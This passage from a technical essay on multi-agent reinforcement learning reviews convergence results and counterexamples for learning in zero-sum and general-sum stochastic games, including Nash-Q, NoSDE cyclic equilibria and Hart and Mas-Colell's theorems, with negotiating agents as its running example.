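so it shrinks exponentially. The two aᵀMb terms cancel only because the row player's gain is the column player's loss. With unrelated payoff matrices they would not cancel, and V could grow.

In a stochastic game, the stage games change during learning because their entries include estimates of future rewards. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Fictitious Play in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, dealt with this by having players update their beliefs about the opponent faster than their Q-values. At each visit to a state, a player updates its belief with step size α and its Q-values with step size β, and the ratio β/α shrinks to zero as visits accumulate. With α = n^(−0.6) and β = 1/n at the nth visit, the belief step is about 6 times the Q-value step after 100 visits, 40 times after 10,000 and 250 times after a million.

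The Q-values then change so slowly that the players are in effect repeating one fixed matrix game while they update their beliefs. Fictitious play brings the beliefs close to an equilibrium of that game before its payoffs shift much. The opponent keeps adapting, but its remaining movement becomes negligible on the slow timescale of the Q-values. Since the best reply to an equilibrium policy earns the value of the stage game, each Q-value update is close to an application of Shapley's operator. That operator is a contraction, so the Q-values converge.

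Each player updates its Q-values alone, so the two sets of estimates may not sum to zero, and the stage games are not quite zero-sum during learning. Much of the proof is devoted to showing that this discrepancy disappears. The players must observe each other's actions, but the only coordination they need is that both use slower steps for their Q-values. This kind of algorithm is an uncoupled learning rule, meaning that a player's updates may use its own payoffs and the observed play, but not the other player's payoffs.

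If the players know the rules of the game and visit every state infinitely often, their beliefs converge to a stationary equilibrium. Their actions may still switch forever, as they did in matching pennies.

Players who do not know the rules must explore with some probability ε, and Sayin and colleagues bound how far the outcome can then be from an equilibrium. Suppose each player's reward lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so a player can never gain more than 20 in total by switching policies. With ε = 0.01, their formula allows a gain of about 1,600, which rules out nothing. The bound falls below 20 only when ε is below about one in 8,000. Play may well be much closer to equilibrium than the bound guarantees, but nobody has proved that it is.

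Nearly zero-sum games also have an error bound. If the sum of the players' rewards always stays between −d and d, the long-run error in the Q-values is at most d(1 + γ)/(γ(1 − γ)²), or about 211d at γ = 0.9. The total payoff in the demand game ranges from 0 to 10, so d is 5 even after subtracting a constant. The bound is then above 1,000, although no discounted payoff in that game exceeds 60.

### Policy gradients with unequal steps

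An opponent's actions are often hidden, and many practical systems use policy gradient methods, which directly adjust a policy in whichever direction seems to raise the reward. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2020) studies two players who use these methods while observing only the state, their own actions and their own rewards. If both use the same step size, their policies can circle the equilibrium at a constant distance, even in a matrix game with exact gradients. Averaging the policies over time solves this problem in matrix games but may not in stochastic games, because the total reward depends on the product of choices made in successive states, and the average of several good policies can be a bad one.

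Daskalakis and colleagues gave one player much smaller steps than the other. For an accuracy of ε, the slow player's steps are proportional to ε^10.5 and the fast player's to ε^6. At ε = 0.1, the fast player's steps are about 30,000 times as large, ignoring constants. The fast player therefore stays close to a best reply, so the slow player in effect learns to do well against an opponent who always finds the best reply, which is what defines a minimax policy.

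The guarantee covers only the slow player. In a randomly chosen episode, that player's policy is on average within ε of the best it could guarantee. The number of episodes needed grows polynomially in 1/ε, the size of the game and a measure of how hard some states are to reach. To get a good policy for the other player, the players have to repeat the procedure with the roles reversed.

The players also have to agree beforehand on which of them will learn slowly. A designer who trains both sides can easily arrange this, but agents from two rival companies have no obvious way to agree on it. Anne Condon found a similar asymmetry in 1990 in a simpler class of stochastic games. Play could cycle when both players computed best responses in each episode, but it converged when one player did so and the other used policy iteration.

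### Decentralized Q-learning

*Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for different roles. Each player sees only the state and its own rewards and actions, and need not know that it has an opponent. It keeps a Q-value for each of its own actions in each state. It also keeps a separate estimate of each state's value, which it updates more slowly. Because the Q-values are averages over the opponent's behaviour, they contain enough information about that behaviour for the player to respond to it.

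A player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. At τ = 0.2, if one of two actions has a Q-value 0.2 higher than the other, the player picks it 73% of the time. The player also divides each learning step by the probability of the action taken, so that the Q-values of rarely chosen actions don't change more slowly on average.

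When both players follow these rules, their value estimates converge close to the equilibrium values, and weighted averages of their policies converge close to an equilibrium. The remaining error is proportional to the final temperature. Sayin and colleagues simulated a game with five states, three actions per player and γ = 0.6, ending at a temperature of 0.0002. For this game, the theorem bounds the error in the values at about 0.007, while the values can be as large as 2.5. The estimates settled near the equilibrium in 20 runs.

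The theorem guarantees exact convergence if the temperature falls to zero, but the temperature must fall extremely slowly. In a second simulation, Sayin and colleagues started it at 0.07. On their schedule, a million visits to a state lower it only to 0.066, and halving it would take about 10^98 visits, so in practice this is another approximate result.

These results do not cover two ordinary Q-learners. An ordinary Q-learner takes the maximum over its Q-values, keeps no slower value estimate and does not randomise in a graded way, and the proof depends on changing all three. According to the supplementary materials, independent Q-learning can easily diverge in stochastic games. Two ordinary Q-learners cannot settle in matching pennies, even though it is a zero-sum game.

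### Finite-sample bounds and mixed opponents

Decentralized Q-learning comes with no estimate of how long it takes to converge. In 2023, Zaiwei Chen and colleagues provided such an estimate for another algorithm whose players see only their own rewards. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026) describes that algorithm as a nested loop, in which each player adjusts its policy in an inner loop while holding its value estimates fixed, and updates the estimates only when the inner loop ends. The players do not communicate, but the guarantee depends on both running inner loops of the same length.

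Most of these theorems apply only when both sides run the same algorithm, which competitors have little reason to do. In 2023, Yuksel Arslantas, Muhammed Sayin and two co-authors addressed this with a family of fictitious-play methods. Two players can use different methods from the family, even if they learn at different rates or only one observes the other's actions. In repeated matrix games, the methods converge despite these differences. In stochastic games, the proof requires a sufficiently small discount factor, meaning that players put little enough weight on future payoffs, so it may not cover patient negotiators.

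The actor-dual-critic algorithm, which Donmez and colleagues published in February 2026, has three parts that update at different speeds. A fast critic estimates the Q-values of the player's own actions, an actor moves the policy gradually toward the action that looks best, and a slow critic updates the values of the states. As in decentralized Q-learning, the players observe only the state and their own actions and rewards, and need no coordination.

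In fictitious play, the average that converges is in the opponent's beliefs. The actor's policy is itself a running average of past best replies, and the player draws its actions from it, so the policy in use converges. It approaches an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than 2ε/(1 − γ)² times the largest reward, where ε is the exploration rate. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, with rewards between −1 and 1, this bound is 2, compared with about 1,600 for fictitious play.

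In simulations with three states, γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.002, the average gain from switching strategies fell below the guaranteed limit of 0.1 over ten runs of 10 million steps. Donmez and colleagues only sketch the zero-sum proof, which closely follows the earlier ones. Their main new result concerns games in which all players receive the same reward.

### Convergence of the policies in use

A company deploys its agent's current policy, so last-iterate convergence is the more useful guarantee. Daskalakis and colleagues left it open for policy gradients in 2020. Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues proved it in 2021 for a related gradient method, and Yang Cai and colleagues proved it in 2023 for players who learn from a single unbroken run of play. Chen and colleagues added another result in 2024.

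*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, October 2026) gives the best rate so far. All four bounds apply to players who see only their own rewards, and measure the total the two players could gain by switching strategies.

| Result | Policies covered | Bound after t rounds shrinks like | Rounds needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Final policies, with high probability | t^(−1/8) | 256 times as many |
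| Cai and colleagues | Every round, with high probability | slightly slower than t^(−1/9) | more than 512 times as many |
| Chen and colleagues | Final policies, on average | t^(−1/8) | 256 times as many |
| Zhang | Every round, with high probability | t^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |

Zhang's algorithm also keeps the target still while the players learn. Each player holds its value estimates fixed until play has visited every state at least once, so that even rarely visited states get an update before the stage games change. The player then changes each estimate by a limited amount. Meanwhile, a faster running average filters noise out of the rewards. A penalty on very small probabilities keeps the policies away from the extremes and makes them move toward a single point instead of circling. The penalty shrinks as the value estimates improve.

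A much faster rate may not be possible when players see only their own payoffs. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in matrix games with this limited information, no uncoupled method can make the policies in use converge faster than t^(−1/4), by one measure of average error. With exact information about the payoffs, the error can shrink by a constant factor each round.

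The guarantee is still weak in absolute terms. Suppose each player has two actions, γ = 0.9, rewards are between 0 and 1, and getting from any state to any other takes at most 10 rounds on average. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Zhang's bound falls below 1 after about 3 trillion rounds, in a game where the total discounted reward is at most 10. Worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic, so this figure doesn't predict actual performance. But no negotiator will play enough rounds for the theorem to guarantee that its policy is good.

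### Which states the players must visit

A player can't learn the value of a state it stops visiting, so every convergence proof for learners needs some condition on how often states recur. These conditions fit negotiation badly, even when it is zero-sum.

Suppose two agents play the alternating-offers game repeatedly, starting afresh after each deal or breakdown, and the state includes the round number. Donmez and colleagues assume that any state can follow any other in a single step, but round 3 can lead only to round 4 or to a new negotiation. Zhang assumes a limit on the average time between any two states, whatever policies the players use, but players who always accept the first offer never reach round 10. The convergence guarantee for the exact version of decentralized Q-learning doesn't apply for the same reason.

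The approximate version still applies because it requires only that some sequence of actions leads from each state to every other, and players can reach any round by continuing to refuse. It also keeps the temperature above zero, so the agents always have some chance of refusing. However, it requires both players to observe the full state, which negotiators with private valuations cannot do.

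## Counterexamples in general-sum games

Shapley's contraction works because the value of a zero-sum stage game never changes by more than the largest change in its payoffs. A general-sum stage game has no such value. The natural substitute is each player's payoff at a Nash equilibrium, but that payoff can change by much more, and then the update is no longer a contraction.

### Nash-Q

Nash-Q, which Junling Hu and Michael Wellman proposed in 1998, makes this substitution. Each learner keeps a table for every player, including its opponents, so it has to observe everyone's actions and rewards. After each step it updates player i's entry for the joint action (a, b):

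new Qᵢ(s, a, b) = (1 − α) · old Qᵢ(s, a, b) + α · [ rᵢ + γ · Nashᵢ(Q₁(s′), Q₂(s′)) ],

where Nashᵢ is player i's payoff at a Nash equilibrium of the stage game that the tables define in the next state. With one player this is ordinary Q-learning, and in a zero-sum game it is minimax-Q.

If a stage game has several equilibria, the learner needs a rule for selecting one. One such rule picks the equilibrium with the largest total payoff and breaks ties in favour of the row player. In the demand game, both unequal deals total 10, so the rule picks the one where the row player is hard and the column player is soft, and the row player's value is 6. If the column player's payoff in the other unequal deal rises by 0.01, a common change in estimates based on noisy samples, that deal totals 10.01, the rule switches to it, and the row player's value falls to 4. With γ = 0.9, the row player's estimate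 for the preceding state changes by 1.8, whereas a contraction would allow at most 0.009.

Two learners may also select different equilibria, for example if each picks the one that favours itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists such mismatches as a cause of divergence.

### Bowling's counterexample

The convergence proof in Hu and Wellman's original paper assumed that every stage game, both during learning and at the end, has an equilibrium that is either a global optimum or a saddle point. At a global optimum, every player gets its highest payoff in the game. At a saddle point, no player gains by deviating, and no player loses if its opponent deviates. The proof relied on a lemma that, under this assumption, each update is a contraction toward the correct Q-values.

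Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, refuted the lemma with a three-state game. The players pass through a state with no rewards, play a two-by-two game once, and then reach a final state with a value of zero. The table shows the two-by-two game with one choice of payoffs.

| Joint action | Correct payoffs | Estimated payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Top, left | 1, 1 | 1.1, 1.1 |
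| Top, right | 0.8, 1.1 | 0.9, 1 |
| Bottom, left | 1.1, 0.8 | 1, 0.9 |
| Bottom, right | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8 |

With the correct payoffs, bottom is better for the row player and right is better for the column player, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is therefore bottom-right, a saddle point worth 0.9 to each player. With the estimated payoffs, top and left are better, so the only equilibrium is top-left, a global optimum worth 1.1 to each. Both games satisfy the assumption, and no estimate is off by more than 0.1.

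With γ = 0.9, the next update sets the value of the preceding state to 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. The correct value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the largest error has grown from 0.1 to 0.18. A better rule for selecting equilibria would not help, because each game has only one.

This refutes the lemma, but Nash-Q still converges in Bowling's game. No further rewards follow the two-by-two game, so updates there only have to learn its immediate rewards. Once those estimates are accurate, updates also correct the value of the preceding state. The counterexample invalidates the convergence proof, so convergence in other games is no longer guaranteed.

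Bowling traced the flaw to a case the proof had skipped, in which the correct stage game has a saddle point and the estimated one has a global optimum. The lemma holds if all the stage games, estimated and correct, have equilibria of the same kind. But nobody can check this in advance, because the correct values are unknown, and value estimates that meet the condition may stop meeting it after the next update. Bowling concluded that these limitations prevent a real guarantee of convergence.

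### What the 2003 proof requires

*Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) presents a corrected convergence theorem. Besides the usual conditions on learning rates and exploration, the theorem requires either that every stage game encountered during learning has a global optimum or that every one has a saddle point. The learners must also use that equilibrium consistently in their updates.

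Either condition restores the contraction. A player's payoff at a global optimum is the largest entry in its own table, and the largest entries of two tables differ by no more than the tables do. At a saddle point, a player can guarantee its equilibrium payoff by keeping its policy, and the opponent's policy prevents it from getting more. So that payoff is the minimax value of the player's own table, and Shapley's bound applies. The error grew in Bowling's example because the update compared a largest entry with a minimax value.

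The demand game meets neither condition. It has no global optimum because no outcome gives both players 6. Hard against soft is not a saddle point, because the hard player drops from 6 to 0 if the other also switches to hard. The randomised equilibrium is not a saddle point either, because each player's average falls from 4 to 2.67 if the other switches to always playing hard. Most bargaining fails both conditions for similar reasons. The two sides disagree about the best price, so there is no global optimum, and either can hurt the other by refusing a deal that benefits both, so that deal is not a saddle point.

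Shoham and colleagues had trouble finding natural games that meet the conditions, apart from zero-sum games and games where all players receive the same payoff. They also thought it extremely unlikely that a game would satisfy the conditions at every intermediate step of learning.

Nash-Q's convergence conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Hu and Wellman tested the algorithm in two grid games whose stage games violated them. Learning always converged in the game with one set of equilibrium Q-values, but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three. Agents were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path with Nash-Q than with single-agent Q-learning. Even when only one agent used Nash-Q, both did better than when neither did. Two games are limited evidence, but they suggest that having several equilibria, as negotiations usually do, causes more trouble in practice than violating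 the formal conditions.

### Friend-or-Foe Q and correlated-Q

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, split Nash-Q into two simpler algorithms, one for each condition. Friend-Q values a state at the largest entry in the learner's own Q-table, assuming the other player will help it get that payoff. Foe-Q uses the minimax value, assuming the other player will do as much harm as possible. Someone has to tell the learner which kind of opponent it has. Neither algorithm needs the opponent's payoffs or has to select an equilibrium. Both always converge because updates based on the largest entry or the minimax value are contractions.

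In 2003, Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall proposed correlated-Q, which uses a correlated equilibrium of the stage game. In such an equilibrium, a referee draws a joint action at random and privately tells each player its part, and no player can gain by disobeying. This is stricter than a coarse correlated equilibrium, because players may deviate after hearing the referee. Greenwald and Hall offered several rules for selecting an equilibrium, including a utilitarian rule that maximises the total payoff and an egalitarian rule that maximises the lowest payoff.

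| Algorithm | What it assumes about the other player | Two copies in the demand game |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-Q | It plays its part in the selected equilibrium | 6 and 4 if they select the same unequal deal, 0 each if each selects its own favourite |
| Friend-Q | It will help | Both play hard and get 0 |
| Foe-Q | It will do the most harm it can | Both play soft and get 4 |
| Correlated-Q, egalitarian | It obeys a shared referee | A coin decides who gets 6, and each averages 5 |

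Friend-Q and Foe-Q both converge in the demand game, but not to an equilibrium.

Correlated-Q gives the best result here, and the egalitarian rule also removes the jump, so adding 0.01 to one payoff changes the players' values by only about 0.0025. The rule does not remove the jump in general, because both versions of Bowling's two-by-two game have only one correlated equilibrium, the Nash equilibrium, and correlated-Q makes the same error there. Correlated-Q had encouraging simulations but no convergence proof for general-sum games. Shoham and colleagues saw no reason to think that the players would have access to the signal the algorithm computes. Two companies' negotiating agents could use a public random number, but they would first have to negotiate an agreement to do so.

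### Turn-taking games

In all these examples, players move simultaneously, whereas negotiators normally alternate. In *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (2005), Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman found turn-taking games in which these algorithms cannot learn a stationary equilibrium. This happens even though only one player has a choice in each state. The equilibrium of the stage game is then that player's best action, so unless two actions tie, the algorithm doesn't have to choose between equilibria or randomise.

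In their example, the player who has the turn can keep it or send it to the other player. The example uses γ = 3/4 and the following rewards, with player 1's listed first.

| Who has the turn | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Player 2 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

No pair of stationary policies without randomisation is an equilibrium:

- If player 2 always keeps the turn, player 1 should send it. Sending is worth 0.75 × 12 = 9 to player 1, and keeping is worth 4.
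- If player 1 always sends, player 2 should send too, since it earns 3 each time the turn comes back. This is worth about 5.14 to player 2, against 4 for keeping.
- If player 2 always sends, player 1 should keep, which is worth 4 instead of 0.
- If player 1 always keeps, player 2 should keep, which is again worth 4 instead of 0.

Zinkevich and colleagues call these "NoSDE" games, for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium". They proved that each has exactly one stationary equilibrium and that it is randomised. In this game's equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

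Player 2 must send with a probability that makes player 1 indifferent between keeping and sending. Keeping the turn forever is worth 4 to player 1, so sending must also be worth 4, which means player 2's turn must be worth 4/0.75 = 5.33 to player 1. That turn is worth 3 + 0.75 × 5.33 = 7 to player 1 if player 2 keeps and 0.75 × 4 = 3 if player 2 sends. These values average to 5.33 only if player 2 sends with probability 5/12.

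Player 2's own Q-values contain no trace of that number. Keeping and sending are both worth exactly 4 to player 2, and a tie is compatible with any probability. The full table of both players' Q-values doesn't help either, because a game with slightly different rewards has the same table:

| | Player 1 keeps | Player 1 sends | Player 2 keeps | Player 2 sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-values in both games | 4, 4 | 4, 6 | 7, 4 | 3, 4 |
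| Rewards in the original game | 1, 0 | 0, 3 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Rewards in the altered game | 1, 0.25 | 0.25, 3 | 3.25, 1 | 0, 0.25 |

In the altered game, both players send with probability 1/2 at equilibrium. An algorithm that derived its policy from perfectly learned Q-values would play the same way in both games, so it would be wrong in at least one. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that every NoSDE game has a counterpart with the same equilibrium Q-values but a different equilibrium policy.

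They also mention a possible solution, which is to store the value of each state as well as the Q-values. The state in which player 1 moves is worth 4 to player 2 if player 1 keeps and 6 if player 1 sends. Its average value to player 2 is 5.33 in the original game and 5 in the altered one, so player 1 must send with probability 2/3 in the original game and 1/2 in the altered one. Zinkevich and colleagues knew of no algorithm that used this information.

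### Cyclic equilibria

Value iteration applies the same updates as these algorithms, but with known rules instead of samples. In the original game, starting from estimates of zero, it never settles. It ends up repeating a sequence of five policies. Zinkevich and colleagues showed that the sequence is itself a kind of equilibrium if the players follow it in reverse order:

| Stage | Player 1, if it has the turn | Player 2, if it has the turn |
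|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | Send |
| 2 | Send | Send |
| 3 | Send | Keep |
| 4 | Keep | Keep |
| 5 | Keep | Keep |

In a cyclic equilibrium, players repeat a fixed list of stationary policies, and none can gain by deviating at any stage. They move through the list by a shared clock, regardless of what the other has done, so there are no threats or rewards like those in Tit for Tat. In this game, play soon falls into a pattern in which player 2 sends the turn, player 1 sends it straight back, and player 2 keeps it for three rounds. In the long run, player 1 averages 1.8 a round and player 2 averages 1.2, so both do better than in the stationary equilibrium, where they average about 1.21 and 1.13.

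To see how common such cycles are, Zinkevich and colleagues generated 1,000 random turn-taking games for each combination of two to five states and two to ten actions. Value iteration failed to find a stationary equilibrium in some games. Nearly half of these had no deterministic stationary equilibrium, and the rest had one that value iteration missed. Value iteration reached a cycle of 100 policies or fewer in 99.99% of the games.

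In 26% of the games with simultaneous moves, ten states and three actions per player, every selection rule tested failed to reach a stationary equilibrium. The utilitarian rule reached a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time. The payoffs and transitions were random, so the percentages don't carry over to negotiations, but they show that the failures are not confined to a few contrived cases.

Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich (2006), in a talk also called *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, gave an example closer to a drawn-out dispute. Players A and B take turns until one of them quits. If A quits, A gets 1 and B loses 2. If B quits, A gets 2 and B loses 1. If γ is above 1/2, the players' best replies again form a cycle. A prefers to wait if B is about to quit, but B prefers not to quit if A is willing to wait.

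At γ = 2/3 the game has a cyclic equilibrium with four stages, and in one of them both players pass. As the players become more patient, such stages make up more of the cycle, rising to 5 of 8 at γ = 0.9 and 693,146 of 693,149 at γ = 0.999999. In the last case, players who start at the beginning of the run of passes pass the turn almost 700,000 times before B quits, and by then discounting has halved the payoffs. This long stalemate is still an equilibrium because neither player gains by deviating.

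The theorem about Q-values applies only to algorithms that derive their policy from the current Q-values. Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2019), in *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, avoided this limitation by running a separate no-regret algorithm in each state. Such an algorithm's average reward ends up at least as good as that of the best fixed action in hindsight. The algorithm treats the Q-values as rewards and chooses its policy from their whole history, so two games with the same final Q-values can still lead to different policies. In experiments on NoSDE games, with suitable no-regret algorithms, the policies in use converged to the stationary equilibrium, but they proved convergence only for single-agent problems and some limited extensions, not for NoSDE games.

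Michael Littman, who introduced minimax-Q and helped discover the NoSDE games, later wrote in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that it is "not really clear that the general sum setting can be meaningfully solved".

### A claim-checking game

In a game with a single state, learners can also keep adjusting to each other without converging. Suppose a seller either tells the truth about a product or bluffs, and the buyer either believes the claim or pays to verify it. The seller's payoff comes first.

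| | Buyer believes | Buyer verifies |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Bluff** | 5, 1 | 0, 2 |

If the buyer believes the seller, the seller should bluff. The buyer should then verify, so the seller should tell the truth, and the buyer should go back to believing. In the only equilibrium, the seller bluffs half the time, so believing and verifying are both worth 2 to the buyer. The buyer verifies 40% of the time, so telling the truth and bluffing are both worth 3 to the seller.

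If both players keep switching to the best reply to the other's last action, they cycle through all four outcomes and spend a quarter of the time in each. The seller then averages 2.75, less than the 3 it could guarantee by always telling the truth. Even the average behavior doesn't match the equilibrium, because the buyer verifies half the time instead of two times in five.

Fictitious play does better, because this game is a zero-sum game in disguise. Multiply the buyer's payoffs by 2.5. Then subtract 3 from the seller's payoff whenever the buyer believes and 0.5 whenever the buyer verifies. Finally, subtract 7.5 from the buyer's payoff whenever the seller tells the truth and 4.5 whenever the seller bluffs. The result is:

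| | Buyer believes | Buyer verifies |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth** | 0, 0 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| **Bluff** | 2, −2 | −0.5, 0.5 |

These subtractions don't change a player's best replies, because the amount subtracted depends only on what the other player does. Fictitious play uses only best replies, so it follows the same path in both games. By Robinson's theorem, the players' beliefs converge to the equilibrium, although their actions keep switching.

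The rescaling preserves incentives but not welfare. In the original game, if the seller told the truth and the buyer believed it, the buyer would get 3 instead of its equilibrium payoff of 2, and the seller would be no worse off. In a true zero-sum game, no outcome can make one player better off than at equilibrium without making the other worse off. The rescaling is also less useful when there are several states, because a player's actions then influence which states come later, and so which amounts are subtracted from its payoffs.

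### Shapley's three-by-three game

Any two-by-two game whose best replies cycle can be rescaled like this, so a counterexample to the convergence of averages has to be larger. Lloyd Shapley found one in 1964, in which each player picks A, B or C. The row player wants to match the column player, and the column player wants to be one letter ahead of the row player, with A following C.

| | A | B | C |
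|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **C** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each letter a third of the time, and each gets an average payoff of 1/3. Suppose two players use fictitious play and both start with A. The column player switches to B. After a while the row player switches to B too, then the column player switches to C, and they keep cycling through the letters in this way.

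Fictitious play also cycles in matching pennies, where the swings in the averages die out, but here the runs get longer too quickly for that to happen. A player changes its action only when the other's new favourite has overtaken the old one in the full record of past play, and that takes longer as the record grows. Each run eventually lasts about 1.47 times as long as the previous one (the exact ratio λ satisfies λ³ = λ² + 1). A full circuit of six runs then takes about ten times as long as the circuit before it, so recent play always outweighs everything earlier. The share of past rounds in which a player chose any given letter therefore keeps swinging between about 13% and 59% instead of settling at a third.

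The players earn more this way than they would at the equilibrium. After the start, they never both get 0, so one of them earns 1 in every round. Each player's long-run average stays between about 0.41 and 0.59, compared with 1/3 at the equilibrium. A negotiator who looked only at earnings would therefore not notice the failure to converge.

Shapley's game shows that beliefs in fictitious play do not converge in every game. It does not show how often fictitious play fails in other games, or rule out other learning rules. Two players who knew both sets of payoffs could calculate the equilibrium and play it from the first round. Negotiators rarely know each other's payoffs, so the more relevant question is whether any uncoupled learning rule, meaning one that does not use the other player's payoffs, could reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. No single game can settle this, because someone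 could always design a rule that works for that game.

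## Theorems that rule out convergence to Nash equilibrium

No uncoupled rule can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game if the players adjust smoothly and respond only to current play. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proved this without assuming anything about the players' rationality, whereas Nachbar's objection concerns players who best-respond to their beliefs. Rules that drop one of the theorem's conditions can do better, but usually have a drawback that matters to negotiators.

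### What an uncoupled negotiator knows

A buyer who asks for the seller's lowest acceptable price may not get an honest answer, because the seller gains by overstating it. Negotiators therefore usually have to use uncoupled rules, which don't depend on the other side's payoffs.

The players in the theorem see each other's exact policies, such as a 40% chance of verifying a claim, whereas a real negotiator sees only individual actions. Convergence therefore fails because the players don't know what the other side wants, even though they know exactly how it behaves.

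### The conditions

Time runs continuously, and player i's policy xᵢ changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ),

where x lists every player's current policy and uᵢ is player i's own payoff function. This equation contains three of the theorem's conditions:

- The rule is uncoupled, because Fᵢ does not depend on the other players' payoffs.
- The rule is deterministic, so the same policies and payoffs always produce the same change.
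- The players have no memory beyond current play, and no clock.

Hart and Mas-Colell also require Fᵢ to be continuously differentiable and small deviations from equilibrium to die out exponentially. They then describe certain games with a single equilibrium. For any range of payoffs around such a game, however narrow, no choice of the Fᵢ that meets these requirements converges from every starting point in all the games within that range.

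The range of games matters because convergence is easy to guarantee in a single known game. A designer who knew the game's equilibrium x* could use the rule dx/dt = x* − x, which converges to x* in a straight line from any starting point. In other games, each player would have to recalculate x* from everyone's payoffs, so the rule would no longer be uncoupled.

### The hidden payoff

*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) breaks the proof into short steps. The game has three players in a ring. Each chooses one of two actions and wants to differ from the next player. Player i earns aᵢ for choosing the first action when the next player chooses the second, 1 for the reverse, and 0 if they match. Every aᵢ is close to 1. In 1993, James Jordan introduced the version in which every aᵢ equals 1.

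Three players in a ring cannot all differ from the next one, so in equilibrium they randomise. Player 3 will only do so if its two actions earn the same against player 1. If player 1 chooses its first action with probability x₁, this requires a₃(1 − x₁) = x₁, which gives x₁ = a₃/(1 + a₃). Player 1's equilibrium policy therefore depends on player 3's payoffs and not on its own. With a₁ = a₂ = 1, the equilibria are:

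| a₃, which player 1 does not know | How often players 2 and 3 choose their first action | How often player 1 chooses its first action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 47.4% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 50% | 52.4% |

Player 1 has the same payoffs in all three games and faces the same policies. If a₃ is 0.9, player 1 is in equilibrium at 47.4%, so its rule must leave it there. The rule has the same inputs when a₃ is 1, so it also leaves player 1 at 47.4% in that game, where the equilibrium is 50%. The same holds for every other probability near 50%, so player 1 never corrects its own deviation while the other two play 50–50. The same argument applies to players 2 and 3.

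Near the equilibrium, a matrix J describes how deviations evolve. The entry in row i and column j is the effect of player j's deviation on the rate at which player i's policy changes. Deviations grow or shrink like e^(λt), where λ is an eigenvalue of J, so they all die out exponentially only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. The diagonal entries, which measure how each player responds to its own deviation, are all zero. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of these entries, so their real parts add up to zero and cannot all be negative.

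For example, suppose each player lowers the probability of its first action at a rate equal to how far the next player's probability exceeds 50%. The eigenvalues are then −1 and 0.5 ± 0.87i, and the last two produce cycles that keep widening.

### What this means for two players

The same thing happens in the claim-checking game, where the seller bluffs half the time in equilibrium and the buyer verifies 40% of the time. If verifying gets cheaper and the buyer's payoff from it rises from 2 to 2.2, the seller's equilibrium bluffing rate falls to 40%. But the seller's payoffs and the buyer's equilibrium policy stay the same, so the seller gets no signal to bluff less. With smooth rules and no memory, both diagonal entries are again zero. If the seller bluffs less when the buyer verifies more, and the buyer verifies more when the seller bluffs more, both eigenvalues are imaginary, and small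 deviations circle the equilibrium instead of dying out exponentially.

The theorem doesn't apply to fictitious play because fictitious play isn't smooth. A player's best reply changes abruptly when the other player's record crosses the point of indifference. Beliefs in fictitious play converge in the claim-checking game but not in Jordan's ring.

Hart and Mas-Colell also give a two-player example in which neither player randomises. Each player picks a point on a disc and wants to be as close as possible to a target. Near the centre, the target lies in the same direction as the other player's point but twice as far from the centre. The only equilibrium is for both to choose the centre. Now consider another game, in which player 2 just wants to be at a point y. When player 2 is there, player 1 has to settle at 2y. Player 1 cannot rule out that it is in this second game, so it must also head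 for 2y in the original game when player 2 is at y. Player 2 simply follows a similar rule, so each player aims twice as far from the centre as the other, and some small deviations from the centre grow.

Some families of games avoid the problem. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's own payoffs determine the opponent's, so a player using an uncoupled rule already has the missing information. The theorem therefore does not contradict the convergence proofs for those games. It also does not rule out convergence to the two unequal deals in the demand game. In each deal, either player would do strictly worse by switching actions alone, so a small disturbance does not change anyone's best reply.

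### Adding memory and chance

*Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) studies players who can randomise their moves, remember past rounds and observe everyone's actions. If the players use only the last round, no uncoupled rule leads them to a pure equilibrium (one without randomisation) in every game that has one. A player whose last action was a best reply has to repeat it, because the other side's payoffs might make that round's actions an equilibrium. In some games, this repetition prevents the players from reaching the actual equilibrium.

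Two-player games in which every best reply is unique are an exception, and the demand game is one of them. Its players reach equilibrium if each repeats its last demand when that was a best reply and otherwise picks at random. When both make the same demand, neither demand is a best reply, so both players pick at random. Half the time, one then picks hard and the other soft, and they keep those demands because both are best replies. This takes two rounds on average.

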